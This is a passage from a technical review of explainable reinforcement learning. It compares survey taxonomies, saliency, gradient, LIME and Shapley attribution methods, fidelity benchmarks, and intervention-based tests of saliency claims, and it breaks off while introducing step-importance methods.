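# Local, time-step and causal explanations of reinforcement learning agents, for analysis and for engineering

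## What an explanation of a reinforcement learning agent can be about

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. The agent acts in an environment, such as a game, a simulated robot or a computer network, and receives a numerical reward after each action. Over many attempts, it adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Many agents now store what they have learned in a deep neural network, whose weights do not show in understandable terms why the agent acts as it does. Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL) is the study of how to make the behaviour of such agents understandable. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers. These papers try to explain quite different things, which causes much of the field's disagreement over terms.

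### States, actions and returns

At each time step $t$ the environment is in a state $s_t$, which is usually a list of features such as positions, speeds or pixel values. The agent picks an action $a_t$ and receives a reward $R(s_t, a_t)$, and the environment moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$ with probability $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$. Together with a distribution over starting states and a discount factor $\gamma$, these parts make up a Markov decision process, the standard formal model of the problem. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. In many problems the agent sees only part of the state, called an observation.

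The policy, written $\pi$, is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. A deterministic policy assigns one action to each state. A stochastic policy gives each action a probability $\pi(a \mid s)$. One run from a starting state to the end is an episode, and the record of its states, actions and rewards is a trajectory. The return is the total reward of the episode, usually discounted so that later rewards count for less:

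$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $T$ is the last step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 received ten steps from now adds about 0.35 to the return.

A return belongs to one trajectory. The same agent in the same starting state may earn a different return next time, because both the environment and the policy can involve chance. Value functions average over that chance. Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025), in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define the state-value function as

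$$V^{\pi}(s) = \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid s)\Big[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^{\pi}(s')\Big]$$

and the action-value function as

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a) \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\, Q^{\pi}(s',a')$$

$V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ if the agent follows its policy from there. $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$, whether or not the policy would have chosen it, and follows the policy afterwards. The difference is the advantage, $A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$. Suppose a state has two available actions, with $Q^{\pi}$ values of 0.8 and 0.2, and the policy picks the better one three times in four. The state's value is then 0.65, and the actions have advantages of 0.15 and −0.45.

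The value $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ depends on the agent's policy $\pi$, so a low value may mean that $a$ is a poor action or that $a$ leads to states which this agent handles badly. The same action might have a high value for a better-trained agent. In deep reinforcement learning, these values are estimates learned by a network, so an explanation based on them can reproduce the network's errors.

### A key, a lamp and a door

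A small invented environment makes the kinds of explanation easier to compare. Each episode lasts three steps. At step 1 the agent may pick up a key or leave it. At step 2 it chooses between two actions that have no effect. At step 3 it may push a door or stand still. Pushing the door while holding the key earns a reward of 1, and nothing else earns any reward. There is no discounting, so the return is either 1 or 0. A lamp lights when the agent holds the key. The trained agent always takes the key, and at step 3 it pushes the door only if the lamp is lit.

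In a second version of the environment, the lamp may be broken, and a broken lamp stays dark even when the agent holds the key. Everything else is the same.

Someone watching the first version might ask why the agent pushed the door, or which of the three steps determined the return. They might also ask whether the lamp has anything to do with the door opening, and what would have happened if the agent had left the key on the floor.

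### Four questions to ask of an explanation

Surveys of explainable AI commonly sort methods by when the explanation arises and by how much it covers. *Explainability in reinforcement learning* (Krajna, Brcic and colleagues, 2022) starts from these two distinctions, and *TREX* (2026) still presents them as the common taxonomy. Methods also need to be sorted by what the explanation is about and by whether it claims association or causation. The four distinctions are independent, or nearly so.

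Explanations differ in when they arise. An intrinsic explanation comes with the agent, because its designers restricted the policy to a form that people can read, such as a short decision tree. A post-hoc explanation comes after training and leaves the agent unchanged. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (2026) describes the simplest intrinsic case, in which an agent on a small problem keeps its action-values in a table and a user can see from the table why it prefers one action. The same paper separately classifies methods that add an explaining component to the training algorithm so that a user can step in while the agent is still learning. Goel, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Black Box*, argue for explanation during training. Their agents simulate attackers on a computer network, and such agents may commit early to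 a narrow tactic or keep replaying stale experience long before the reward curve shows a problem.

What an explanation is about depends on which model is being explained. Suppose a researcher fits a decision tree to imitate a trained network. The tree is a surrogate, a simpler model that people read to explain the network post hoc. If the developers then discarded the network and let the tree choose the actions, the same tree would be an intrinsically readable policy. Saulières separates the two cases and counts 54 works in which the agent has a readable policy from the start and 34 in which researchers fit a surrogate to an opaque one.

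An explanation is local if it concerns one decision or one episode, and global if it concerns the whole policy. This is the most useful definition, but authors use the word "local" differently. Krajna and colleagues define a local explanation as one that accounts for a specific decision. Cheng and colleagues use the word for a method that finds the critical time steps in one trajectory, which is a whole episode.

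Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu (2022) use "local" in another sense in *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*. They explain where the policy leads within a fixed distance of the current state, and the policy determines the distances. They treat states as points in a graph and give the edge from $s$ to $s'$ the length $-\log f(s,s')$, where $f(s,s')$ is the probability that an agent following the policy moves from $s$ to $s'$ in one step. Since logarithms turn products into sums, the shortest path between two states is also the most probable one. Two states are close if the policy tends to lead from one to the other, even if the agent acts differently in them. The method groups states by this distance and then picks out the states in each group that lie on many of the paths to other groups.

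In a grid world of four connected rooms, the groups roughly matched the rooms, and the picked states roughly matched the doorways. When Luss and colleagues grouped states by the agent's action instead, the groups were scattered across the grid. For large problems, they give the method only the states within $N$ moves of the current one. For small problems, they give it every state, and the same algorithm then describes the whole policy. They thus use "local" to mean a neighbourhood of states whose size the user sets, which covers more than a single decision and can grow until it is global.

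An explanation of a whole policy can also cover single decisions more easily than an explanation of single decisions can cover the policy. Luss and colleagues point out that a decision tree summarises a whole policy and can still explain a single decision, since one can follow a state down its branches. A reel of selected trajectories also summarises a policy, but it cannot explain a decision that is not in the reel.

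An explanation of a reinforcement learning agent can be about an action, an outcome or a mechanism. An explanation of an action accounts for the agent's choice, often with an attribution, which scores each input feature by how much it contributed. An explanation of an outcome accounts for the result of the episode, for instance with step importance, which measures how much the return depends on what the agent does at a given time step. An explanation of a mechanism describes how one thing causes another, either inside the policy or in the environment.

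In ordinary speech, it can be hard to separate explanations that point to an input from those that point to a consequence. Krajna and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that stops. One could say that it stopped because a pedestrian appeared in front of it, or because it would otherwise have hit the pedestrian. They call the first explanation reactive and the second proactive. Saulières makes a similar distinction among methods that explain single actions, and finds 54 works on the importance of input features and 31 on expected outcomes. He finds only 13 works that explain a whole sequence of actions, which is the kind of explanation one would look to for why a game was lost. His search stopped at papers from 2024.

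An explanation can also be about how the agent came to be as it is. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani and colleagues, 2022), a different work from Saulières's despite the title, groups explanations under three headings. One covers explanations that trace present behaviour to past experience in training or to parts of the decision process, such as the reward. The other two cover feature importance and the policy's long-term behaviour.

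An explanation can describe an association, meaning that two things vary together in the recorded episodes, or a causal effect, meaning that changing the first would change the second. Causation has a direction, unlike association, and a causal estimate must also account for confounders, which are third variables that affect both. In a strategy game, for example, two armies may both grow simply because the match has been running for a while. Their sizes are then associated, although neither need be a cause of the other.

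The surest support for a causal claim is an intervention, which means forcing a variable to take a particular value. Without one, the claim rests on assumptions about what else could have produced the pattern. A causal claim also has to specify which system it is about. If a researcher alters some pixels and the network picks a different action, the pixels have a causal effect on the network's output. This test cannot show whether the object those pixels depict has any effect on the return.

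The labels answer different questions, so several can apply to one method. *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) offers explanations that are post-hoc, because the agent has already finished training; local, because each explanation covers a single recorded step; and causal, because the method estimates which quantities in the game affect which others.

### How surveys divide the field

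Saulières writes that researchers have not agreed on a taxonomy, and he proposes his own. He classifies methods by what they explain (a policy, a sequence of interactions or an action) and how they explain it. The distinction between intrinsic and post-hoc methods belongs to the "how". Causal methods are a small category under single actions, with five works that explain a choice through its effects on features of the next state. This category suits those works well enough, but it would suit a causal graph drawn from hundreds of episodes less well, since such a graph is not about any particular action.

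Cheng and colleagues use four headings, none of them specific to causal models. The first three name what a method scores. Feature-level methods score the parts of an observation. State-level methods score time steps. One of these, StateMask, trains a second network to mark the steps at which a random action would barely affect the final reward. Dataset-level methods score training examples, for instance by estimating how the model would change if one example had been missing. The fourth heading, model-level, covers intrinsic explanation, in which methods make the policy itself readable.

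For cyber agents, Goel and colleagues compare five groups of methods:

- post-hoc local explanations;
- policy-level and intrinsic explanations;
- explanations of trajectories and behaviour;
- causal and counterfactual explanations, where a counterfactual is what would have happened in the same episode had one thing been different;
- diagnostics based on reward.

This scheme is the most likely to mislead, because it lists "post-hoc local" and "causal" as separate groups, as though a method could not be both. But the paper's own comparison table marks the causal group as post-hoc and as explaining individual decisions. The table also rates each group's "diagnostic utility" and gives the top mark only to the paper's own framework. This rating concerns what a method reveals about learning while it is under way, so a low mark does not count against a method meant for a finished agent.

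The surveys classify methods differently, which makes a particular method hard to find. Each survey puts EDGE (Guo et al., 2021), for example, in a different category. EDGE learns from many recorded episodes to predict the final reward, and then marks the time steps that mattered most in a given episode.

| Survey | Main division | Where EDGE stands |
|---|---|---|
| Krajna and colleagues | Reactive or proactive | Proactive; also global and post-hoc |
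| Cheng and colleagues | Feature, state, dataset or model | State-level; also global |
| Saulières | Policy, sequence or action | Sequence-level |
| Goel and colleagues | Five groups of methods | Policy-level and intrinsic |

Each of these placements is reasonable. The model behind EDGE draws on many episodes, so it can look global, but its output concerns one episode, so it can also look local. Readers who want to compare methods are better off asking the four questions of each one than relying on the category it is listed under. Of the 238 works that Saulières places squarely within the field, only 55 compare their explanations with those of another XRL method.

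### Fidelity

Fidelity is how well an explanation matches what drives the agent or its return. It is separate from whether people like the explanation. Readers answering a questionnaire may rate a heat map as clear and helpful even when it highlights the wrong pixels.

Cheng and colleagues describe the usual test of an explanation's fidelity. Researchers disturb a fixed number of the features or time steps that the explanation ranks as critical, then measure how far the agent's performance falls. Suppose that an agent scores 100 on average. Random actions at the ten steps that one method marks as critical reduce the score to 40, and random actions at another method's ten steps reduce it to 70. The first method has the higher fidelity on this test. The opposite test disturbs the parts that the explanation ranks as unimportant. If the explanation is faithful, performance should barely fall.

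A fidelity score means little unless one knows how it was measured. The number of disturbed parts has to be equal across methods, and the kind of disturbance matters because a blurred image and a blacked-out one are different inputs to a network. *XRL-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for XRL methods, uses four fidelity metrics together. It also ranks importance by both absolute and signed value, so an element with a strongly negative score can come first in one ranking and last in the other. A surrogate can be tested more directly, as Zhang and colleagues do, by checking whether it predicts the agent's actions.

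Whether an explanation is faithful also depends on what it is meant to explain. An input may determine which action the agent picks at a time step when the choice does not affect the return. An explanation that highlights this input is faithful to the policy, but it would score zero on a test that measures only the return.

### Analytical and engineering use

Explanations have two broad uses. In analytical use, people use an explanation to understand, predict, compare or audit an agent without changing it. In engineering use, they feed the explanation into a procedure that changes the agent. A common example is refinement, which is further training of an already trained agent, aimed at its weak points.

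This is a working distinction, not an established one. The closest match in the literature is Cheng and colleagues' contrast between user-oriented and developer-oriented explanations. They argue that users without technical knowledge need a plain-language account of the agent's strategy, because highlighted frames leave them to work out the rationale themselves. Developers need detail about the agent's internals, in a form they can act on when they refine the policy.

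But their contrast is about who reads the explanation, which does not determine how it is used. A developer who compares two finished agents to decide which one to deploy is using explanations for analysis. Explanations can also serve engineering when laypeople give them. Cheng and colleagues themselves describe work by Van Waveren and colleagues (2022) in which people who may have no expertise look at an agent's failure and point out what it should have done instead. The agent then trains again with those corrections.

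The two uses call for different evidence. An explanation used for analysis should be tested by whether people who have it predict the agent better than people who don't, or find faults that others miss. For engineering, the agent has to perform better after a change based on the explanation than it would have after the same amount of ordinary training. An explanation that passes one test may still fail the other. For example, a list of critical time steps may be a very good guide to where an agent should practise without helping the reader understand why those steps are critical.

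Attacks are hard to classify as either analysis or engineering. An adversary who knows the critical steps of an episode can do a great deal of harm by forcing a bad action at just those few steps. A developer who stages such an attack to see how fragile the agent is is auditing it, since the policy itself has not changed. If the developer then retrains the agent on the episodes it lost, they are using the same explanation for engineering.

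## Explaining one action by the inputs behind it

When an agent's input is an image, the attribution scores for an action form a heat map over the frame, called a saliency map. Saulières's *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* lists 32 works that produce saliency maps for agents. Fifteen of them take the scores from an attention mechanism, a part of the network that weights regions of the image. Zuo, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Why the Agent Made that Decision* that developers have to train such a mechanism together with the agent, so it cannot explain an existing agent.

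Most post-hoc methods compare the agent's output on the real input with its output when part of the input is removed. But a neural network needs a value for every input, so the method must replace the removed part with other values. The methods differ mainly in which replacement values they use and which output they measure.

### Blurring part of the screen

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blur one small patch of the screen at a time. For a frame $I_t$ and a pixel $(i,j)$, the altered frame is

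$$\Phi(I_t,i,j) = I_t \odot (1 - M(i,j)) + A(I_t) \odot M(i,j)$$

Here $A(I_t)$ is a blurred copy of the whole frame, $M(i,j)$ is a mask with values between 0 and 1 that peaks at $(i,j)$ and fades with distance, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The result is the original frame with a soft blur around $(i,j)$. If the ball in Pong is at that point, its pixels spread out and its position becomes less certain.

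The agent's network gives each action a number, called a logit, before it converts these numbers into probabilities. Let $\pi_u(I_{1:t})$ be the list of logits after the frames up to time $t$, and let $I'_{1:t}$ be the same frames with the last one blurred. The saliency of the point is

$$S_{\pi}(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t}) \rVert^2$$

A second map uses the agent's estimate of $V^{\pi}$ in place of the logits, so it marks the regions that affect the estimated return. Both maps square the change, which removes its sign, so a patch that made the chosen action more likely looks the same as one that made it less likely.

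Greydanus and colleagues used the maps to study a Pong agent that won more than 95% of its games, often with a shot the built-in opponent could not return. As the ball approached, the map highlighted the agent's own paddle and little else, not even the ball. They concluded that the agent had learned a fixed routine against a predictable opponent. Their explanation is plausible, but the agent had a memory of earlier frames and the method blurs only the latest one, so the ball could score low because the agent had already stored its path.

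### Gradients

A gradient measures how fast an output changes when one input changes by a tiny amount. For an output $f(x)$, such as the logit of the chosen action, the score of input $i$ is $\partial f / \partial x_i$. Greydanus and colleagues found maps of these scores hard to read on Atari. They argue that following the gradient tends to lead away from realistic images, so the changes it identifies may have no physical meaning.

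Gradients also miss inputs whose effect has levelled off. Take $f(x) = \min(x, 1)$ at $x = 2$. The gradient is 0, although setting the input to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients solve this by adding up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline $x'$, often a black image, to the real input:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

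In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second. The integral is 0.5, and multiplying it by 2 gives a score of 1, which is the full change in the output. The scores of all inputs always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. But they depend on the baseline, and a black screen is not a neutral baseline in a game where black means empty space.

### Isolating the chosen action

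A blur map marks anything that changes the agent's output, including things that have little to do with the action being explained. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) shows this with a chess position in which the program Stockfish moves a bishop to trap a rook and a queen. White's own queen plays no part in the tactic, but earlier methods highlight it because removing it makes White's position much worse whatever the move.

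Their method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), removes one feature, such as a chess piece, to turn the state $s$ into $s'$. It then compares the action-values in the two states. The feature should matter specifically to the chosen action $\hat a$, so SARFA measures the drop $\Delta p = P(s,\hat a) - P(s',\hat a)$, where

$$P(s,\hat a) = e^{Q(s,\hat a)} \Big/ \sum_{b} e^{Q(s,b)}$$

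The feature should also be relevant, meaning that its removal should not reshuffle the other actions. SARFA applies the same formula to the other actions alone, before and after the removal, and computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ between the two distributions, which is 0 when they are identical. The saliency combines both parts in a harmonic mean:

$$K = \frac{1}{1 + D_{KL}}, \qquad S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

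Suppose that three actions have values of 2, 1 and 0, and the agent picks the first.

| Effect of removing the feature | $\Delta p$ | $K$ | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three values fall by 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The value of the chosen action falls from 2 to 0 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.62 |
| The value of the third action rises from 0 to 3 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

The top row resembles the white queen, and SARFA rightly scores it zero. The bottom row resembles a black pawn in the same position, whose removal makes a different move attractive. Puri and colleagues want such features to score low, but the relevance term only lowers the score from 0.59 to 0.48. The term lowers the score more when the alternative move was very unlikely to begin with.

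To test the maps, Puri and colleagues asked three strong players to mark the pieces that mattered for the correct move in each of 100 chess puzzles. SARFA identified those pieces better than both Greydanus and colleagues' method and an earlier one that measures only the fall in $Q(s,\hat a)$. Its maps therefore agree with expert opinion, but this is weaker evidence of fidelity, since Stockfish may find the same move in a different way.

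### Fitting a simple model around one state

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) fits a surrogate that only has to be accurate near one state. It makes many altered copies $z$ of the state, records the agent's output $f(z)$ on each, and gives more weight $w(z)$ to copies that are closer to the original. It then chooses the coefficients of a linear model to minimise

$$\sum_z w(z)\Big(f(z) - \beta_0 - \sum_i \beta_i z_i\Big)^2$$

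The coefficient $\beta_i$ is the score of feature $i$. With images, LIME usually switches whole patches of similar pixels on and off.

In the environment with the key, the lamp and the door, if the copies of a state at step 3 vary the key and the lamp separately, the fit gives the lamp a coefficient of 1 and the key a coefficient of 0. In real play, the lamp is lit exactly when the agent holds the key, so a regression on those states alone could not show which of the two the agent uses. To separate their effects, LIME has to include states that the environment never produces.

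### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among cooperating players. For an agent, the players are the $n$ input features, which form the set $F$. Let $v(C)$ be the agent's output when only the features in a subset $C$ are available. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n - |C| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\big]$$

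The formula gives the average change in the output when feature $i$ is revealed, taken over all possible orders of revealing the features one at a time. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) illustrates this with a parliament in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. Any two parties make a majority, so each party gets a Shapley value of one third.

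Shapley values are the only scores that meet four fairness conditions. They add up to the difference between $v(F)$ and $v(\emptyset)$. Features that always make the same difference get the same score, and a feature that never makes any difference gets 0. If two games are combined in some proportion, their scores combine in the same proportion. These conditions do not determine what $v$ should be, and reinforcement learning has several candidates. Beechey and colleagues, who first presented their framework in 2023, distinguish the agent's action, its expected return and a prediction of that return.

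When $v(C)$ is the probability of the chosen action, the scores explain the policy. When $v(C)$ is the expected return, the agent acts on partial information in the state being explained and on full information everywhere else, so the scores measure how much its return depends on having each piece of information in that state. When $v(C)$ is a prediction, the agent's behaviour stays the same and only the predictor loses information. Shapley values for an agent's value network explain predictions in this way, and Beechey and colleagues argue that earlier work had not explained outcomes.

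Their example is a game of noughts and crosses between two perfect players, where the agent must block a line or lose. The opponent's two marks get the highest scores for the expected return, because an agent that could not see them might fail to block. Every square scores 0 for the predicted return, because perfect play always ends in a draw and so nothing on the board helps to predict the result.

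Calculating Shapley values exactly soon becomes impractical, because each added feature doubles the number of subsets. SHAP is a family of faster methods, most of them approximate. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses this problem for agents.

### The key and the lamp

At step 3, the trained agent holds the key, sees a lit lamp and pushes the door. Computing Shapley values for this action requires reference states from which to draw the missing features. Suppose that in half of these states the agent holds the key and the lamp is lit, and in the other half neither is true. The trained agent always takes the key, so these states would have to come from episodes in which researchers made it leave the key half the time. Suppose also that the method draws each missing feature independently of the others.

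With nothing known, the lamp is lit in half of the draws, so the agent pushes with probability 0.5. Knowing that the agent has the key does not change this, because the policy ignores the key and the lamp is still a random draw. Once the lamp is known to be lit, the agent always pushes. There are two orders in which to reveal the features, so

$$\phi_{\text{key}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.5 - 0.5) + (1 - 1)\big] = 0, \qquad \phi_{\text{lamp}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1 - 0.5) + (1 - 0.5)\big] = 0.5$$

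This describes the policy correctly. The agent reads only the lamp, and the score predicts that the agent would stand still if the lamp broke. But the scores leave out that the lamp is lit because the agent has the key, so a reader who wanted to know why the agent came to push the door would not learn that picking up the key played a part. Causal Shapley values, which use a causal graph to fill in missing features, are meant to account for such relations.

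When the expected return is explained instead, the key still scores 0 and the lamp 0.5, even though the door cannot open without the key. This is because the calculation removes the agent's information about the key but leaves the key in the agent's hand. The scores change when the explanation is of an observer's prediction. If the observer predicts a return of 1 when the key and the lamp are both present and 0 otherwise, each feature scores 0.375, because the prediction depends on both.

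The scores depend as much on the reference states as on the formula. If the reference states came from the trained agent's own play, the lamp would be lit in all of them, the agent would always push, and both scores would be 0. *ReShap* (2026) reports a real case of this among agents that play Ms. Pac-Man. One agent took the same action throughout its recorded play, and its SHAP scores were negligible. Those scores cannot show whether the agent ignored the screen or would have acted differently in situations outside the recording.

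### Inputs that never occur in play

When the method draws the key and the lamp independently, it sometimes gives the agent a state with the key and a dark lamp, which never occurs in the first version of the environment. An agent that reads only the lamp and one that reads only the key would behave identically in every real episode. Their scores differ only because the method includes states that never occur. The first agent gets 0 for the key and 0.5 for the lamp, and the second gets the reverse.

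The alternative is to draw missing features from reference states that match the known features. The lamp is always lit in reference states with the key, so either feature is enough to determine the action, and each scores 0.25. Both agents get the same explanation, and the key gets a score even for the lamp-reading agent, which ignores it.

Beechey and colleagues prefer this conditional method. They argue that a policy's output in an impossible state cannot be interpreted. They also point out that most networks make at least some use of every input, so a guaranteed zero for unused features is less useful than it seems. The choice of method depends on what the explanation is for. In the second version of the environment, lamps can break, and the formerly impossible state becomes an ordinary one. Finding out how the agent will behave there requires the independent draws. The conditional scores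 are safer for describing behaviour in familiar conditions.

The problem is worse for a deep network that takes images as input, because the altered frame may be unlike anything in its training data. Covering part of a frame with a grey square removes information but also adds edges and a colour. If every training frame contained a ball, the network was never trained to act without one. If blurring the ball then changes the network's output a lot, part of that change may be an arbitrary response to an unfamiliar image.

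*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) describes the problem in causal terms. A game has a hidden state, such as the positions of the ball and the bricks, and renders each frame from it. Blurring changes the frame without changing the state, so it produces an image that the game could not have rendered. This is less of a problem in chess, because removing a queen usually leaves a position that could arise in a game, and Puri and colleagues compare only moves that are legal both before and after the removal.

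### Training a network to find the inputs

VisionMask, by Zuo and colleagues, trains a second network to produce the map. They object that methods like blurring follow fixed rules, learn nothing from one frame to the next, and alter each region separately, so the altered pixels may not form a meaningful object.

The explainer network takes a frame $s$ and produces one mask for each action, with a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel. Let $m_a$ be the mask for the action the agent actually chose. VisionMask uses it to make two new frames:

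$$s_m = s \odot m_a + r \odot (1 - m_a), \qquad s_{\tilde m} = s \odot (1 - m_a) + r \odot m_a$$

The first frame keeps the pixels that the mask marks as important and replaces the rest with a constant $r$. The second does the opposite. Both go through the agent, whose weights stay frozen. Training adjusts the explainer until the agent picks its original action on the first frame and has no preference among actions on the second. Other terms in the loss control the masks' average value and smoothness.

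Zuo and colleagues report that, on Super Mario Bros. and three Atari games, VisionMask's F1-score for reproducing the agent's actions from the selected regions was 30.08% higher than that of earlier methods. But unlike those methods, VisionMask trains on almost the same task as this test. Its masked frames are also no more natural than blurred ones. Zuo and colleagues found that their agents were sensitive to masked regions being replaced with zeros or blurred, and chose a different constant for each environment. Since the explainer sees the whole frame, it could also learn mask shapes that push the agent towards the right action regardless of what they reveal.

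### Fidelity scores on six games

*XRL-Bench* compares seven methods on four games whose states are lists of numbers, and five of those methods on two Atari games. It also introduces one of the seven, TabularSHAP, which trains an ensemble of decision trees to imitate the agent and computes Shapley values for the trees.

Two of the benchmark's four fidelity metrics set the features ranked as important (AIM) or unimportant (AUM) to zero and measure how often the agent still picks the same action. The other two add a little random noise to the important (PGI) or unimportant (PGU) features and measure how much the agent's output changes.

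TabularSHAP came first in seven of the eight comparisons that used zeroing. With noise, the ranking changed completely. The results for Cart Pole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, show how far the two kinds of test can disagree:

| Method | AIM (low is good) | AUM (high is good) | PGI (high is good) | PGU (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularSHAP | 0.134 | 0.960 | 0.452 | 0.522 |
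| Integrated gradients | 0.260 | 0.837 | 0.654 | 0.311 |
| LIME | 0.613 | 0.564 | 0.646 | 0.329 |
| SARFA | 0.602 | 0.558 | 0.503 | 0.569 |
| Blurring | 0.556 | 0.574 | 0.411 | 0.569 |

TabularSHAP does extremely well on the zeroing tests, while LIME ranks the features roughly backwards. The noise tests give the opposite result. LIME does well on them, but adding noise to the features that TabularSHAP ranks as important changes the output less than adding noise to the others. The benchmark's developers attribute this to the uncertainty that noise introduces. But zeroing is also flawed in this game, because zero means that the cart is in the centre or the pole is upright. A zeroed feature therefore indicates a good state to the agent instead of missing information.

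On the Atari games, SHAP variants and integrated gradients, which use the network's gradients, mostly beat blurring and SARFA. In Breakout, noise on the pixels that integrated gradients marked as important changed the output about five times as much as noise on the pixels it marked as unimportant (1.812 against 0.364). For SARFA, the two figures were much closer (1.225 and 0.991).

The Pong results are harder to trust. After the benchmark zeroed the pixels that each method ranked as unimportant, the agent's agreement with its original action averaged between 0.148 and 0.169. Pong has six actions, so this is about what random choice would give. Black pixels seem to have disrupted the agent's choice of action wherever they were. For every game, the benchmark also ranks pixels by both absolute and signed score and keeps each method's better result, which favours methods that produce negative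 scores.

### Changing the game instead of the pixels

Atrey and colleagues tested the conclusions that people draw from saliency maps. They searched 90 papers and found that 11 of them used saliency maps as evidence for claims about agents, 46 claims in total. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, beyond describing where it was looking. Only three came with further experimental evidence. Some could not have been tested, such as a claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

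To make such claims testable, Atrey and colleagues restate them in a fixed form: certain objects are salient, so the agent has learned to recognise something, which leads to a certain behaviour. They then change the game state using Toybox, a version of Atari games that lets researchers move objects and edit scores. The game draws the new frame, so the image stays natural. If the claim is true, the saliency should follow the objects in a predictable way. They trained agents on Breakout and on Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, and made three types of saliency map for each.

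A Breakout agent tested by Atrey and colleagues had not learned to aim at tunnels in general, despite the popular claim that agents learn to dig a tunnel through the bricks and aim the ball at it. The agent's saliency maps did highlight the tunnel. But when the researchers shifted the wall sideways, the highlight weakened in one direction and strengthened in the other, and moving the ball and the paddle as well did not restore it. This counts against the claim more than against the map, because an agent that had learned about tunnels in only one place should produce a map that changes this way.

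In Amidar, saliency maps often marked the score displayed on the screen as strongly as the agent's own character. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, ran it backwards, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. The agent earned less reward under these changes, often because it died earlier, so it did use the displayed score, as the maps suggested. But the saliency of the score hardly changed from one condition to the next, so the maps gave almost no information about how the agent used it. The correlation between the change in saliency and the change in reward was between 0.04 and 0.27, and only one of the results was statistically significant.

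The remaining claim, that the Amidar agent watches for enemies that come close, had seemed plausible from watching the saliency maps. But over 1,000 frames, the correlation between an enemy's distance and its saliency ranged from −0.30 to 0.12 across the five enemies, with no consistent direction. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies nearer or farther away, the correlations were all between −0.07 and 0.04. A simple calculation on recorded play would have been enough to cast doubt on the claim, without any intervention.

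Atrey and colleagues conclude that a saliency map is a tool for exploring an agent, and that any explanation drawn from it needs separate evidence. Their experiments cover two games and one training algorithm, so they cannot show how often such explanations fail, but one well-tested failure is enough to show that a convincing map can support a false explanation.

### Newer tests

One response is to look for cases where the right explanation is known in advance. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) argues that saliency research on agents still lacks such cases. It notes that Greydanus and colleagues verified their saliency maps only in an experiment where they had planted the decisive feature themselves, by adding pixels that revealed an expert's move.

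Maier and colleagues therefore rebuilt the Atari console in software so that gradients can pass through it. Their two versions exactly match an established emulator's memory and screen pixels on all 64 games they support. Because the console's workings are known, researchers can check an attribution that traces a pixel back to a byte of memory. Maier and colleagues have so far demonstrated this on the path from the joystick to the screen. When a neural network plays the game, the rebuilt console does not explain why the network chooses an action.

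*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) tests explanations by whether they help predict new decisions. Its benchmark uses Crafter, an open-world survival game, and three agents trained to behave differently: one looks for diamonds, one hoards items and one avoids attacking monsters. A language model reads an explanation of an agent and predicts what that agent will do in an unseen state. The benchmark rates an explanation as more faithful when more of these predictions are right.

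The benchmark also comes with a method that writes explanations from the output of several tools, including SHAP. The method treats SHAP scores as useful but possibly noisy evidence. It verifies draft explanations only with tools whose results come directly from the agent's decisions, such as one that edits the state and records what the agent does. This is close to what Atrey and colleagues recommended, which was using attribution to suggest an explanation and an intervention to test it.

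## Finding the time steps that decided the outcome

*StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) compares two moments in a game of Pong. In the first, the agent has just sent the ball towards its opponent. It could move its paddle at random for several steps without losing anything, because its moves do not affect the ball and are unlikely to affect the opponent. In the second, the ball is about to reach the agent's paddle, and the agent will probably lose the point if it moves at random.

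A saliency map can explain the agent's action at both moments, although the choice affects the return only at the second. Attribution measures how the action depends on the inputs, so it doesn't measure step importance, which is how much the outcome depends on the action. An important action can even have an attribution of 0 for every input. In the environment with the key, the lamp and the door, this happens at step 1 because the trained agent takes the key whatever it observes. If it had left the key, the episode would have ended without a reward.

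Measuring a step's importance directly requires comparing the agent's action with an alternative, and methods differ mainly in which alternative they use. Some methods skip the comparison and instead identify steps that help predict the returns of recorded episodes.

### Gaps between action-values

HIGHLIGHTS, which Dan Amir and Ofra Amir published in 2018, scores a state by the gap between its best and worst actions:

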